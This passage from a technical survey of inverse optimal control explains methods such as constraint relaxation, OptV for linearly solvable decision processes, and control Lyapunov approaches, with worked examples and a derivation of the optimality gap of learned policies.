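*Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) aims to fix a separate problem, caused by limits on the demonstrator. Suppose a motor can push with a force of at most 0.55, and the demonstrator pushes exactly that hard but would push harder if it could. The KKT conditions account for this with a multiplier, an extra unknown that measures how strongly the limit affects the solution. The multiplier must be zero unless the force is exactly at the limit. If noise makes the recorded force 0.548, the learner concludes that the demonstrator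 chose 0.548 freely, perhaps because the reward penalizes effort heavily. With continuous noise, the probability that a recorded force is exactly at the limit is zero, so the learner ignores the limit altogether.

Rickenbach and colleagues replace the limit with a penalty for exceeding it, and prove that this does not change the estimated cost when the demonstrations are noiseless. When there is noise, they average the penalty over the likely errors, which smooths the penalty's sharp corner at the limit. A force just below the limit then still counts partly as a force at the limit. They compared this method with the ordinary one and with a simple correction that treats recorded violations as exactly at the limit. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the weights when the noise was 5% of the average control. Each figure is the mean of ten runs, with ten demonstrations per run.

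| Simulated system | True weights | Ordinary KKT residual | Simple correction | Smoothed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 10, 5, 7 | 4.34 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Inverted pendulum | 10, 5, 7 | 8.60 | 8.50 | 0.86 |
| Bicycle model of a vehicle | 10, 10, 3, 3, 8, 5 | 372.84 | 3.19 | 0.25 |

With almost no noise (0.01%), all three methods were accurate to within 0.01. An error of 373 in weights no larger than 10 makes the ordinary estimate for the vehicle worthless. The simple correction did slightly better than the smoothed penalty on the spring but did almost nothing for the pendulum, since it can't help when noise moves a force from the limit to just below it. The vehicle results held up when the learner's value for the vehicle's length was off by up to 5%, with the smoothed penalty's error rising only to 0.61 at the same noise level. Rickenbach and colleagues measured only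 errors in the weights, not how badly a controller based on the wrong weights would perform.

### A steep local peak

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, start from the maximum entropy model but look only at the neighbourhood of the demonstration. They approximate the total reward there by a quadratic function of the actions, which makes the sum over all paths easy to compute. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood becomes

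½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H|

where g is the gradient of the total reward with respect to the actions, H is its matrix of second derivatives, and |−H| is the determinant of −H. Near a peak H is negative, so the first term penalises a slope at the demonstration. The second term favours a steep peak. In the example with one action, the log-likelihood is −½h(u − a)² + ½ log h, which is largest when h = 1/(u − a)². A flat reward therefore no longer wins by default. Exact demonstrations again push the scale to infinity, because u − a is zero and log h can grow forever.

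The method does not need to solve the forward problem, and with linearised dynamics its computing time grows only in proportion to the length of the path. It also works with demonstrations that are only locally optimal. Levine and Koltun's example is a driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route overall. But the learned reward may have a higher peak elsewhere, so a planner that searches widely could abandon the demonstrated route.

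### Occupation measures

Pauwels and colleagues' convex test covers all routes at once. They describe the demonstrations by their occupation measure, which records how much time the trajectories spend in each region of states and controls. The total cost is the integral of l(x,u) over this measure. Because this integral is linear in the measure, the forward problem becomes a linear program. The dual of that program contains the test's function v and the inequality l + ∇vᵀf ≥ 0.

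Here a small residual does guarantee that the demonstrated path is nearly optimal for l. Suppose v is zero at the target. Integrating the inequality along any path to the target shows that the path's cost is at least the value of v at its starting point. If l + ∇vᵀf integrates to ε along the demonstrated path, that path's cost is exactly this value plus ε, so no other path from the same point to the target can have a cost more than ε lower. The example of the pole that should fall would fail this test, because the inequality must also hold for the falling motion.

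The method guarantees only that the demonstration is nearly optimal for the learned cost. Useless costs that make any behaviour optimal satisfy this guarantee with ε = 0, so the learner must still restrict the cost. Enforcing an inequality at every state and control also takes a lot of computation, even with polynomial approximations. For a robot arm with 14 state variables and seven controls, a general polynomial of degree six has about 296,000 coefficients. Pauwels and colleagues tested the method on academic examples.

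### The methods compared

All the methods in the table assume that the learner knows the dynamics or can sample from them.

| Method | Forward problems during learning | What breaks the tie | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin linear program | None | Largest total margin within a bound | A reward under which the observed policy is optimal |
| Feature matching | One per iteration | Nothing; the true reward isn't needed | Policies, or a mixture, that perform nearly as well as the demonstrator |
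| Maximum entropy | One per gradient step | The most spread-out behaviour with matching features | Feature weights and a random policy |
| Guided cost learning and adversarial methods | Partial policy improvement in each round | The entropy model and the form of the reward | A reward, often a neural network, and a policy |
| Bilevel trajectory fitting | One for each set of weights tried | Smallest distance from the recording | Cost weights and a predicted trajectory |
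| Optimality residuals | None | Smallest violation for weights of a fixed size | Cost weights, possibly with the demonstration at a maximum or saddle |
| Levine and Koltun's approximation | None | Small slope and a steep peak | A reward with a local peak near the demonstration |
| Occupation measures | None | An added restriction on the cost | A cost and a function v that bounds how suboptimal the demonstration is |

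## How can a value function be learned directly?

A learner that guesses a cost must usually solve a forward problem to predict how someone with that cost would behave. In some problems, it can avoid this by guessing the value function instead and using formulas to compute both the policy and the cost from it. Avoiding the forward problem matters most for complicated machines. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) recount that Abbeel and co-workers tried apprenticeship learning on aerobatic helicopters, gave up, and instead recorded human pilots' flights as reference trajectories.

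Control-affine systems with a quadratic cost on effort have such formulas, as does the class of Markov decision processes that Dvijotham and Todorov study.

### Choosing the next state

In a linearly solvable decision process, the demonstrator chooses the probabilities of the next states directly. Each state s has passive dynamics p(s′|s), the probabilities that apply if the demonstrator does nothing. The demonstrator can replace them with any other probabilities π(s′|s), as long as it doesn't make an impossible next state possible, but it pays for the change. One step costs

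q(s) + Σ π(s′|s) log [π(s′|s) / p(s′|s)]

The first term is the penalty for being in state s. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the demonstrator does not change the passive dynamics and grows as π moves away from p.

Let v(s) be the value function. In each state, the demonstrator minimises the second term plus the average of v over the next states. The two combine into

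Σ π(s′|s) log [π(s′|s) / (p(s′|s) exp(−v(s′)))]

which is smallest when π is proportional to the denominator. The optimal policy is therefore

π(s′|s) = p(s′|s) exp(−v(s′)) / E_p[exp(−v(s′))]

where E_p averages over the passive dynamics. Next states with a high future cost become exponentially less likely than they would be without control. The minimum itself is −log E_p[exp(−v(s′))]. Adding q(s) to it gives v(s), so

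q(s) = v(s) + log E_p[exp(−v(s′))]

The name "linearly solvable" comes from substituting z(s) = exp(−v(s)), which turns this equation into z(s) = exp(−q(s)) E_p[z(s′)], a linear equation in z. These formulas apply to a task that ends at a target. With discounting, v(s′) is multiplied by the discount factor. When the demonstrator minimises average cost per step, the formula for q gains a constant term.

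Suppose a hand is near a cup and, without control, is equally likely to land at the cup or drift far away. A demonstrator reaches the cup 80% of the time and drifts away 20%. The first probability is four times the second, so v(far) − v(cup) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If the task ends at the cup with no further cost, v(cup) = 0 and v(far) ≈ 1.39.

Suppose that, without control, a hand far from the cup is equally likely to stay there or move near, and that the demonstrator moves it near 60% of the time. Then v(far) − v(near) = ln 1.5 = 0.41, so v(near) = 0.98. The formula for q gives a cost per step of 0.51 near the cup and 0.22 far from it. The far state has a lower cost per step but a higher total future cost, because the hand still has to pass through the near state.

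### A convex fit

With recordings instead of exact probabilities, Dvijotham and Todorov choose the v that makes the recorded transitions most likely. Apart from a constant, the negative log-likelihood is

L(v) = Σ a(s′)v(s′) + Σ b(s) log E_p[exp(−v(s′))]

where a(s′) is the number of recorded transitions into s′ and b(s) the number out of s. The first sum is linear in v and each logarithm in the second is convex, so every local minimum is a global one. There are no constraints either, and Newton's method works well. Dvijotham and Todorov call the algorithm OptV. They also tried minimising over z instead of v, which is not a convex problem, and found this slower and prone to local minima.

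At the minimum, the number of recorded arrivals in each state equals the number that the fitted policy predicts. Maximum entropy also matches observed visits to expected ones, but it has to compute the expected visits over whole paths. OptV predicts only one step ahead from each recorded state, so it needs no forward solution and can use transitions that don't form a trajectory.

A second algorithm, OptQ, searches over q instead. Its likelihood is also convex, but each evaluation requires solving the forward problem. If v and q each have a separate entry for every state, OptQ gives the same answer as OptV, but more slowly. Dvijotham and Todorov show that Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method is a special case of OptQ in which the passive dynamics make all possible next states equally likely. This assumption is a poor description of many physical systems, such as a pendulum, which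 falls when no control is applied.

### Why the value is unique here

An ordinary soft-optimal policy gives no information about the value function v. A linearly solvable process avoids this problem by restricting the reward. The demonstrator is soft-optimal at temperature 1 and receives a reward of −q(s) + log p(s′|s) for moving from s to s′. The learner already knows log p(s′|s), and q(s) is the same for every next state, so any preference between next states that p doesn't explain must come from v.

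The accuracy of the inferred value therefore depends on the accuracy of the assumed passive dynamics and control cost. If the hand near the cup would have reached it 80% of the time without control, the same behaviour would mean that v(far) and v(cup) were equal. If the control cost were doubled instead, the difference between them would be 2.77 rather than 1.39.

Dvijotham and Todorov say that the policy uniquely defines the cost and value functions. The policy determines only the differences in v between states that can follow the same state, so chains of these comparisons must connect all the states. An end state with a known cost then fixes the remaining constant. In the hand example, one comparison connects the cup to the far state, and another connects the far state to the near one.

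Under these assumptions, the demonstrator must choose the same next-state probabilities in any two states with the same passive dynamics, because v(s′) doesn't depend on the previous state. No v can fit a demonstrator who usually goes left from one such state and right from the other.

### Grid worlds and pendulums

Dvijotham and Todorov first tested OptV on an ordinary decision process that doesn't meet its assumptions. The demonstrator moved around a grid with obstacles, and each move succeeded 90% of the time. All the methods received the exact visitation frequencies of the optimal policy, as if the recordings were unlimited. To apply OptV, Dvijotham and Todorov approximated the grid by a linearly solvable process. This conversion requires known action costs and isn't guaranteed to be accurate.

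On every grid size, OptV was faster than Ng and Russell's method, Abbeel and Ng's method, and a linear-programming method by Syed, Bowling and Schapire. OptQ and maximum entropy gave the same result as OptV but took about 20 times as long. OptV's value function was very similar to the true one, while Ng and Russell's choice of reward led to a quite different one. Abbeel and Ng's method and the linear-programming method recovered the policy exactly. OptV did not, and the cost of its policy was 6% above the optimum on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% above it on a grid of size 40.

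The second test, swinging up a pendulum, suited OptV better because the problem was linearly solvable. Continuous control fits the framework if random disturbances enter through the same channels as the controls. With noise of size σ and a short time step h, the Kullback-Leibler cost becomes h|u|²/(2σ²), a quadratic penalty on control effort. On a grid of 70 by 70 states, OptV's policy was almost exactly optimal, with an average cost of 13.06, compared with 41.15 for Abbeel and Ng's method and 57.21 for Syed's. However, to limit running time, Dvijotham and Todorov allowed Abbeel and Ng's method only 10 possible actions and Syed's only 70, so the comparison is little evidence of how either would perform with finer control.

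The third test used 12,000 recorded transitions from a pendulum that had to keep moving at constant speed in either direction. OptV did poorly here with a separate value for each state. If the pendulum could have entered a state but never does in the recordings, the likelihood keeps improving as that state's value rises to infinity. Dvijotham and Todorov therefore built v from ten smooth bumps and fitted the bumps' positions and shapes as well as their weights. The fitting problem is convex in the weights but not in the positions and shapes, so the algorithm starts by placing the bumps where the data cluster. The adjusted bumps recovered the value function quite accurately.

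### Reading slopes from actions

In a control-affine system, the optimal policy is u = −R⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇V*(x), so each noiseless action gives a slope of the value function at the state where it was taken. For example, if the hand without momentum moves towards the cup at 20 cm/s from 10 cm away, V* has a slope of 20 there (with R = 1).

Li, Todorov and Liu turned this into a regression in 2011. They wrote V̂ as a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps with fixed centres and chose the weights that minimise

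Σ |u + R⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇V̂(x)|²

over the recorded states and actions. The slope of V̂ is linear in the weights, so this is ordinary least squares. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation then gives the state cost. *Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) combines the same two formulas to estimate R as well as the state cost, also without solving a forward problem after each update.

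In *Inverse Optimal Control from Demonstrations with Mixed Qualities*, Lee, Choi and Oh found that Gaussian bumps represent slopes poorly, because each bump is flat at its centre and almost flat far away. They replaced the bumps with a smooth neural network.

Smooth approximations can also cause problems. A value function can have a corner where the best strategy changes (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). Suppose an obstacle stands between the hand and the cup, and the demonstrator goes round whichever side is closer. V* then has a ridge along the line where both routes are equally good. A smooth approximation rounds off the ridge, so near that line the learned policy may steer straight at the obstacle.

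In Lee and colleagues' pendulum experiment, the torque shows how the value changes with angular velocity but doesn't directly show how it changes with angle, so the network has to estimate that slope. A poor estimate doesn't change the policy, but it can make the recovered cost wrong.

### Learning from bad examples

Lee and colleagues also use demonstrations of what not to do. For each action u that someone has labelled suboptimal, they add the penalty

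max(0, ε − |u − û(x)|²)

where û(x) is the learned policy's action in the same state. The penalty is zero once the two actions differ by at least √ε. A good demonstration says what the slope of V̂ should be, while a bad one only rules out a range of slopes. Penalising closeness also makes the problem non-convex, because the permitted actions lie on all sides of the forbidden one.

The bad examples have to be clearly bad. If the best force is 2 and a demonstrator uses 1.9, labelling that action suboptimal with ε = 1 pushes the learned force below 0.9 or above 2.9. Lee and colleagues generated bad pendulum demonstrations by reversing the optimal torque. The reversed torque is usually a bad action, but it is nearly optimal when the optimal torque is close to zero.

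When 5% or 10% of the pendulum data were bad examples, the learner needed fewer recorded actions to match the demonstrator's performance than when all the examples were optimal, and 5% worked best.

They then tried two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, whose dynamics the learner also had to estimate with a neural network. The bad examples were the last five steps before a randomly controlled robot fell over. Including a small share of them again improved performance, but on the hopper larger shares did worse than good examples alone. The full paper reports that 5% was best there, although it lists only 10%, 30% and 50% among the shares tested, and a shorter version reports 10%. Part of the improvement came from the dynamics model, because the falls provided training data from states that good demonstrations never reach. The pendulum result is better evidence that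 bad examples help with the value function itself, since the learner didn't have to estimate the dynamics there.

### Making the value fall towards the target

A policy fitted to recorded slopes may behave arbitrarily away from the recordings, and may even bring the system to rest in the wrong place. Tesfazgi, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning: A Control Lyapunov Approach*, address this by requiring V̂ to be a control Lyapunov function that decreases towards the target under the learned policy. By the inverse optimality theorem, any such function is the value function of some positive cost, though the optimal policy for that cost may differ from the demonstrator's.

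They work in discrete time, with known dynamics

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ) + g(xₜ)uₜ

and a demonstrator whose actions vary randomly around the optimal ones. The variation has to disappear at the target, so that the demonstrator can settle there. Computing the optimal action from V would require the unknown cost and usually a numerical search, so they use a standard stabilising policy in its place:

û(x) = −β[∇V̂(f(x))g(x)]ᵀ

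Here ∇V̂ is the gradient of V̂, written as a row vector, and β is a positive constant fixed in advance. Without control, the system would move to f(x). The policy applies a control that pushes the state from there in a direction that decreases V̂.

For a hand that follows xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ, with V̂ = cx² and β = 0.2, the value they used in their experiments, the policy is û = −0.4cx. With c = 1, each step leaves the hand at 60% of its previous distance from the cup. With c = 6, the hand overshoots to −1.4x and V̂ almost doubles. Requiring V̂ to stay positive and fall at each step restricts c to between 0 and 5. The scale of V̂ depends on β, because doubling β and halving V̂ gives the same policy.

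The learner fits V̂ by kernel regression. It writes V̂ as a weighted sum of functions centred on the recorded states and on the points of a grid, each measuring how similar a state is to its centre. It then chooses the weights that minimise the error in predicting the recorded next states plus a penalty on the complexity of V̂. Errors count less where the demonstrator's actions vary more.

V̂ has to fall in expectation at infinitely many states, which a computer can't check one by one, so Tesfazgi, Lederer and Hirche check only the grid points and require a safety margin there. Let ξ be the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and let L be an upper bound on how fast the expected change in V̂ varies with distance between states. If V̂ falls in expectation by more than Lξ at a grid point, it must also fall in expectation at every state within ξ of that point, so checking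 all the grid points covers every state.

V̂ can't fall any further at the target, so the guarantee leaves out a ball of radius ξ around it. The system is sure to get close to the target but may not settle exactly on it. A finer grid shrinks the ball but takes more computation. With ten points per variable, a system with two state variables needs 100 grid points, and a robot arm with 14 state variables would need 100 trillion.

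They tested the method on four human demonstrations of moving to a target in a plane while avoiding rectangular areas with high costs. They took eleven states from each path, giving 44 data points, and specified the nonlinear dynamics for the task themselves. They used a 10-by-10 grid on a square six units wide, which makes ξ about 0.47 if the grid reaches the edges. In their plot, simulated paths under the learned policy reach the target and resemble the demonstrations. This shows that the method can produce plausible motion from very little data, but they report no error figures to show how accurate the motion is.

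### Fitting the direction, then the strength

Tesfazgi, Sprandl and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the grid with algebra and work in continuous time. Their policy is

û(x) = −λ(x)R⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇V̂(x)

which is the usual optimal policy multiplied by a positive function λ(x). V̂ determines the direction of the push, and λ adjusts its strength from state to state. They compare the motion this policy would produce with the recorded motion, so the data need only contain states.

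V̂ is a polynomial with unknown coefficients. To ensure that it is never negative, the learner tries to write it as a sum of squares. For instance, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y², so it can't be negative. Finding such a decomposition is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software can solve. The test is stricter than necessary, since some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. To make V̂ strictly positive away from the target, the learner subtracts a small positive term from it and requires the remainder to be a sum of squares.

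The policy must also make V̂ fall, which means that

∇V̂ᵀf − λ∇V̂ᵀgR⁻¹gᵀ∇V̂ < 0

everywhere except at the target. This condition is harder to impose because V̂ appears twice in the second term. Tesfazgi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with ẋ = x + u, the dynamics of a hand that an elastic band pulls away from the cup. With V̂ = cx², λ = ½ and R = 1, V̂ changes at the rate 2c(1 − c)x². It falls if c is above 1 or below 0, but not in between. Both −1 and 2 are allowed, yet their average, 0.5, is not, so the set of solutions isn't convex. Requiring V̂ to be positive rules out the negative values in this example, but with two or more state variables the set that remains can still be non-convex.

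Tesfazgi and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting V̂ and λ in turn. The first stage fixes λ and fits V̂ to the demonstrations. V̂ has to be positive and must not be flat anywhere except at the target, but it doesn't yet have to fall along the motion. To rule out flat spots, they require the slope of the new V̂ to stay within 90 degrees of the slope of an earlier guess V̂₀:

∇V̂₀(x)ᵀ∇V̂(x) > 0

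This condition is convex because V̂₀ is already known. A simple first guess for V̂₀ is x₁² + x₂², whose gradient points directly away from the target, so the next V̂ must rise along every straight line out of the target. The learner repeats the process, using each result as the new guess, which allows more winding shapes. It keeps the V̂ with the best fit.

The second stage holds V̂ fixed and chooses λ, another polynomial, to fit the data while making V̂ fall everywhere. This condition is linear in λ, so the second stage is also convex. If the first stage returns V̂ = ½x² for the hand on the elastic band, then λ = ½ gives the policy u = −½x. This policy is too weak to overcome the band, so the second stage has to raise λ above 1. The drawback of splitting the problem is that the first stage may exclude functions that would have fitted better.

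### What the stability guarantee requires

If both stages succeed, the learned policy brings the modelled system to the target from every starting state, including those far from any demonstration. The system may still take a different path from the demonstrator's or run into an obstacle.

The guarantee holds only if the learner knows f and g, both are polynomials, and the drift is zero at the target. A robot arm's equations contain sines and cosines of the joint angles, so the learner would have to approximate them with polynomials, and the guarantee would apply only to the approximation. The task must also have a single target where the motion ends, which walking, for example, does not. Tesfazgi and colleagues argue that longer tasks are often sequences of movements, each with its own target.

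They also argue that a large enough λ will always make V̂ fall if V̂ has no flat spots and meets a condition at states where the controls have no effect. The claim holds if the controls can push the state in every direction, but it can fail with fewer controls. For example, suppose the hand has momentum, so the force changes only its velocity, and V̂ = x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂². This V̂ is positive and has no flat spots except at the cup. At position 2 and velocity 1, a change in velocity doesn't affect V̂ to first order, while the hand's motion away from the cup raises V̂ at a rate of 3. No choice of λ can prevent this rise. The second stage would then find no solution, and the learner would have a V̂ but no stabilising policy.

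### Copying handwriting

Tesfazgi and colleagues tested the method on the LASA handwriting data, in which people drew 30 letters and other shapes seven times each. The learner received 1,000 points from each drawing. Because the recordings don't specify any dynamics, the researchers invented an unstable cubic system for each shape and treated the pen's path as the result of someone controlling that system.

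They compared their method with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and with CLF-DM, a dynamical-systems method that learns a stable pattern of motion but not the controls that would produce it. The table gives the average errors over all 30 shapes, with standard deviations; lower errors are better.

| Measure | Control Lyapunov method | Adversarial method | CLF-DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error × 1,000 | 67 ± 33 | 8 ± 5 | 13 ± 12 |
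| Dynamic time warping | 124 ± 66.4 | 333 ± 33.9 | 70 ± 31.5 |
| Curve mapping | 85.5 ± 35.5 | 334.3 ± 41.5 | 54.5 ± 30.5 |

Dynamic time warping lets one path run faster or slower to match the other, and curve mapping compares the paths' geometry. The control Lyapunov method beat the adversarial method on these two measures, but its mean squared error was about eight times as high. Its mean squared error was much lower on the four shapes that Tesfazgi and colleagues chose to illustrate (4 to 31 on the table's scale) than on the full set. On some fast, complicated drawings, the method skipped part of the shape and headed for the target.

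With the control Lyapunov method, all paths for the four illustrated shapes reached the target. The adversarial method's policy was unstable on the C-shape and stopped in the wrong place on the Z-shape and the trapezoid. However, unlike the control Lyapunov method, the adversarial method didn't have the equations of motion.

CLF-DM had lower average errors than the control Lyapunov method on all three measures, but these are errors in a planned path, which a real machine would need another controller to follow. When Tesfazgi and colleagues added such a controller for the Z-shape, the result depended heavily on how strongly the controller corrected deviations from the path.

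Tesfazgi and colleagues also say that their method represents the demonstrators' intentions better than the other two, because the drawn shapes are clearly visible in plots of V̂. That is hard to conclude from this experiment, because the demonstrators never faced the invented dynamics. If g and R are identity matrices, the policy formula gives λ∇V̂ = f(x) − ẋ wherever the fit is exact. A different invented drift f would therefore have given a different λ∇V̂ for the same handwriting.

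## When is the learned policy optimal?

The measure of a learned policy is its optimality gap, J(x) − V*(x), where J is the policy's true cost, rather than how close V̂ is to V*. For a control-affine system with cost l + ½uᵀRu, this gap has an exact formula that depends only on how far the learned controls are from the optimal ones along the learned policy's path.

### A formula for the gap

Write π* for the demonstrator's optimal policy. At u = π*, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation reads

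l + ½π*ᵀRπ* + ∇V*ᵀ(f + gπ*) = 0

and the formula for the optimal policy gives ∇V*ᵀg = −π*ᵀR. Now let the learner apply some other control u. Along its path, V* changes at the rate

dV*/dt = ∇V*ᵀ(f + gu) = −l − ½π*ᵀRπ* − π*ᵀR(u − π*)

Adding the running cost to both sides leaves a square on the right:

l + ½uᵀRu + dV*/dt = ½(u − π*)ᵀR(u − π*)

Integrating the running cost over the whole path gives J(x). Integrating dV*/dt gives the total change in V*, which is −V*(x) if the learner reaches the target, because V* is zero there. So

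J(x) − V*(x) = ½ ∫ (u − π*)ᵀR(u − π*) dt

The formula reproduces the 8% gap found earlier for the hand without momentum, where V* = x², π* = −2x and the learner uses u = −3x. This learner deviates from the optimal control by x. Starting from x = 1, the hand is at e⁻³ᵗ at time t, so the gap is ½∫e⁻⁶ᵗdt = 1/12. A learner that uses u = −x deviates just as much at each position, but its hand takes three times as long to cover the same distance, so the gap is 25%.

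*Reinforcement Learning Policies in Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2021) proves this identity for linear systems under any stabilising linear policy. Its version has no factor of ½ because its cost has none. With random disturbances, the gap becomes an average over possible paths. *An optimal control perspective on diffusion-based generative modeling* (2022) gives the version with a deadline, where the gap is half the expected integral of the squared difference between the two controls.

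Misfit on the data compares the learner's controls with the demonstrator's along the demonstrator's path, but the integral is taken along the learner's path. If the learner reaches states that the recordings don't cover, its errors there add to the integral, however well it fits the recordings.

Markov decision processes have a similar formula. Taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards has value Q*(s,a), so the action loses V*(s) − Q*(s,a). The learned policy's total shortfall is the discounted sum of these losses over the states it visits. In the version of the reach with cells, consider the learner that stops next to the cup. Staying put there has Q* = −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9, and the optimal value is −1, so the learner loses 0.9 at every step. The discounted sum of these losses is 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9, so the learner's value is −1 − 9 = −10.

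When the learned policy comes from V̂ through the usual formula, its control differs from the optimal one by −R⁻¹gᵀ(∇V̂ − ∇V*). Its excess cost is therefore roughly quadratic in the slope error. In the hand example, a slope that is 50% too steep raises the cost by 8%, and one that is 25% too steep raises it by 2.5%.

### Reaching the target

A learner that never reaches the target keeps accumulating cost. This can happen even if the learner has inferred the cost correctly and its V̂ satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation exactly. For the hand on the elastic band, with ẋ = x + u, let the cost be ½x² + ½u². Both V = 1.207x² and V = −0.207x² solve the equation. The positive solution gives u = −2.41x, which brings the hand to the cup, but the negative one gives u = 0.41x, which pushes the hand away from the cup in the same direction as the band, so the total cost is infinite.

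You et al. ran into this problem when they trained a neural network on 10,000 random states of a two-dimensional version of the same system. The mean squared error in the equation fell below 10⁻⁴, but the network had converged to the unstable solution, and its policy drove the system away from the target. They prove that a solution to the undiscounted equation gives a stable system if it is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the running cost is also positive everywhere except at the target, the system converges to the target. They therefore built a network whose output is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, whatever its weights are. On a simulated cart with a pole and a simulated drone, this network converged to the stable solution in all five runs, while an ordinary network reduced the error just as far but still gave unstable controllers.

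The control Lyapunov methods make V̂ decrease along the learned policy's trajectories, which rules out an infinite gap caused by missing the target. The policy may still reach the target along a suboptimal trajectory.

### Matching actions at a few states

Suppose the hand follows ẋ = u with cost ½x² + ½u². Then V* = ½x² and the optimal policy is u = −x. A learner sees two noiseless actions, −1 at x = 1 and −2 at x = 2, and returns the V̂ with slope

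x(1 + (x − 1)²(x − 2)²)

The added term is zero at both recorded positions, so the learned policy matches both actions exactly. Between them it is never more than about 6% too fast. Closer to the cup, the error grows, and in the last stretch the hand moves almost five times too fast. The gap from x = 1 is

½ ∫ x(m − 1)²/m dx, with m = 1 + (x − 1)²(x − 2)²

taken from 0 to 1. This comes to 0.056, or 11% of the optimal cost of 0.5. From x = 2 the gap is about the same size in absolute terms but only 3% of the optimal cost, since nearly all the damage happens below x = 1. On the other side of the cup, where the learner has no data, things are much worse. From x = −1, the learned policy costs eleven times the optimum.

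This V̂ satisfies a stability requirement because it is zero at the cup, rises on both sides, and falls along every path under its own policy. Multiplying the added term by ten preserves both recorded actions and the stability guarantee, but nearly triples the cost from x = 1. Larger factors can make the gap arbitrarily large.

Restricting the form of V̂ would solve the problem here. If the learner knew that V* had the form cx², one exact action would determine c, and the policy would be right everywhere. But most of the information would come from the assumption about V*, and the data could contradict that assumption only if there were more actions than unknown coefficients.

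### The noiseless case in discrete time

Tesfazgi, Lederer and Hirche make a claim about noiseless demonstrations for their 2021 method, which uses the closed-form policy

û(x) = −β[∇V̂(f(x))g(x)]ᵀ

for the system xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ) + g(xₜ)uₜ. They prove that some V̂ reproduces the recorded trajectories exactly. With exact data and no penalty on complicated functions, they argue, the learned and optimal policies then agree on the data. Both policies move downhill on their functions, so if V* is convex, the gradients of V̂ and V* should point in the same direction at the data and their level sets should be "similar". They acknowledge that a gap between the learned and optimal policies may remain.

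The existence proof turns each recorded action into a required slope for V̂ at the point f(x). As long as different states have different values of f(x), each requirement applies at a different point, and a smooth function can have any chosen slopes at finitely many points. The method also requires V̂ to fall towards the target, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

Sometimes no function can do both. Suppose the hand follows xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ, and a demonstrator at position 1 first steps to 2 and then to the cup at 0. This detour is optimal if the direct step from 1 has a high enough penalty, which is possible because the penalty may depend on both state and action. V̂ must slope downwards at 1 to reproduce the first step and upwards at 2 to reproduce the second. Its slope is therefore zero somewhere between 1 and 2. At that point the learned policy leaves the hand where it is, so V̂ can't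 fall.

The proof doesn't use the demonstrator's optimality either, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the demonstrator is optimal. Suppose the demonstrator always overshoots, with u = −1.5x. With β = 0.2, V̂ = 3.75x² reproduces every action and satisfies the stability requirement, since each step cuts V̂ to a quarter of its previous value. Yet no cost of the form l(x) + ½Ru², with R positive, makes this policy optimal. From 1, the demonstrator lands on −0.5, although a step a third as long would have taken it to 0.5, so it must prefer −0.5 to 0.5. From −1, it lands on 0.5 when a shorter step would have taken it to −0.5, so it must also prefer 0.5 to −0.5, which is a contradiction.

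If the demonstrator is optimal and the fit is exact, the learner's policy matches the demonstrator's at the recorded states. In discrete time, this can guarantee more than it does in the continuous example with two samples. If the dynamics are deterministic and the recording contains every step of a trajectory up to the target, a learner that starts in the same state repeats the whole trajectory, so its gap from that state is zero. Isolated single steps don't give this guarantee, because the learner's next state may not have been recorded.

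**Level sets.** Even a learned policy that equals the optimal one at every state need not come from a V̂ with the right level sets. Let the hand move in a plane with xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ. The cost per step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q has 1 and 4.5 on its diagonal and R = 2I, and there is no discounting. Each direction can be solved separately, which gives

V*(x) = 2x₁² + 6x₂² and π*(x) = (−0.5x₁, −0.75x₂)

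V* is convex, and its curvature in the second direction is three times that in the first. If the closed-form policy matches π* everywhere, then because f(x) = x, the slopes of V̂ must be 0.5x₁/β and 0.75x₂/β, and the ratio of its curvatures is only 1.5. At the point (1, 1), the gradient of V* makes an angle of 72 degrees with the first axis, and the gradient of V̂ makes an angle of 56 degrees. The optimality gap is zero, but the level sets of V* and V̂ are different ellipses.

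The cause is where each policy evaluates the gradient. In discrete time, the optimal action satisfies

u = −½R⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇V*(f(x) + g(x)u)

so it depends on the slope of V* at the state where the action lands. The closed form uses the slope at f(x), where the system would have gone without any control. From (1, 1), the optimal action lands on (0.5, 0.25). The gradient of V* there is (2, 3), which has the ratio of 1.5 that the learner attributes to the starting point.

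A large penalty on effort keeps actions small and the two points close together. Raising R to 200I lowers the ratio for V* to 2.2 and raises the ratio for V̂ to 2.0. The distortion disappears in the limit of small steps.

The closed form has a further limitation. For a linear system with g equal to the identity matrix, it can reproduce the whole optimal policy only if R and the matrix P of the value function commute (RP = PR). They always commute if R penalizes every control equally, but usually don't if the penalties differ and the directions interact. When they don't commute, no single V̂ gives the optimal policy everywhere, even though for any finite set of recorded actions there is some V̂ that fits them perfectly.

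### Functions with the same level sets

In continuous time, the optimal policy uses the gradient at the current state, so the problem of where to evaluate it does not arise. Tesfazgi and colleagues give a condition from earlier work under which their 2024 policy,

û(x) = −λ(x)R⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇V̂(x)

is exactly optimal. It requires V* and V̂ to have level sets of the same shape, which they express as

∇V*(x) = λ(x)∇V̂(x)

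for some positive function λ. Substituting this into the policy turns it into −R⁻¹gᵀ∇V*, which is the optimal policy.

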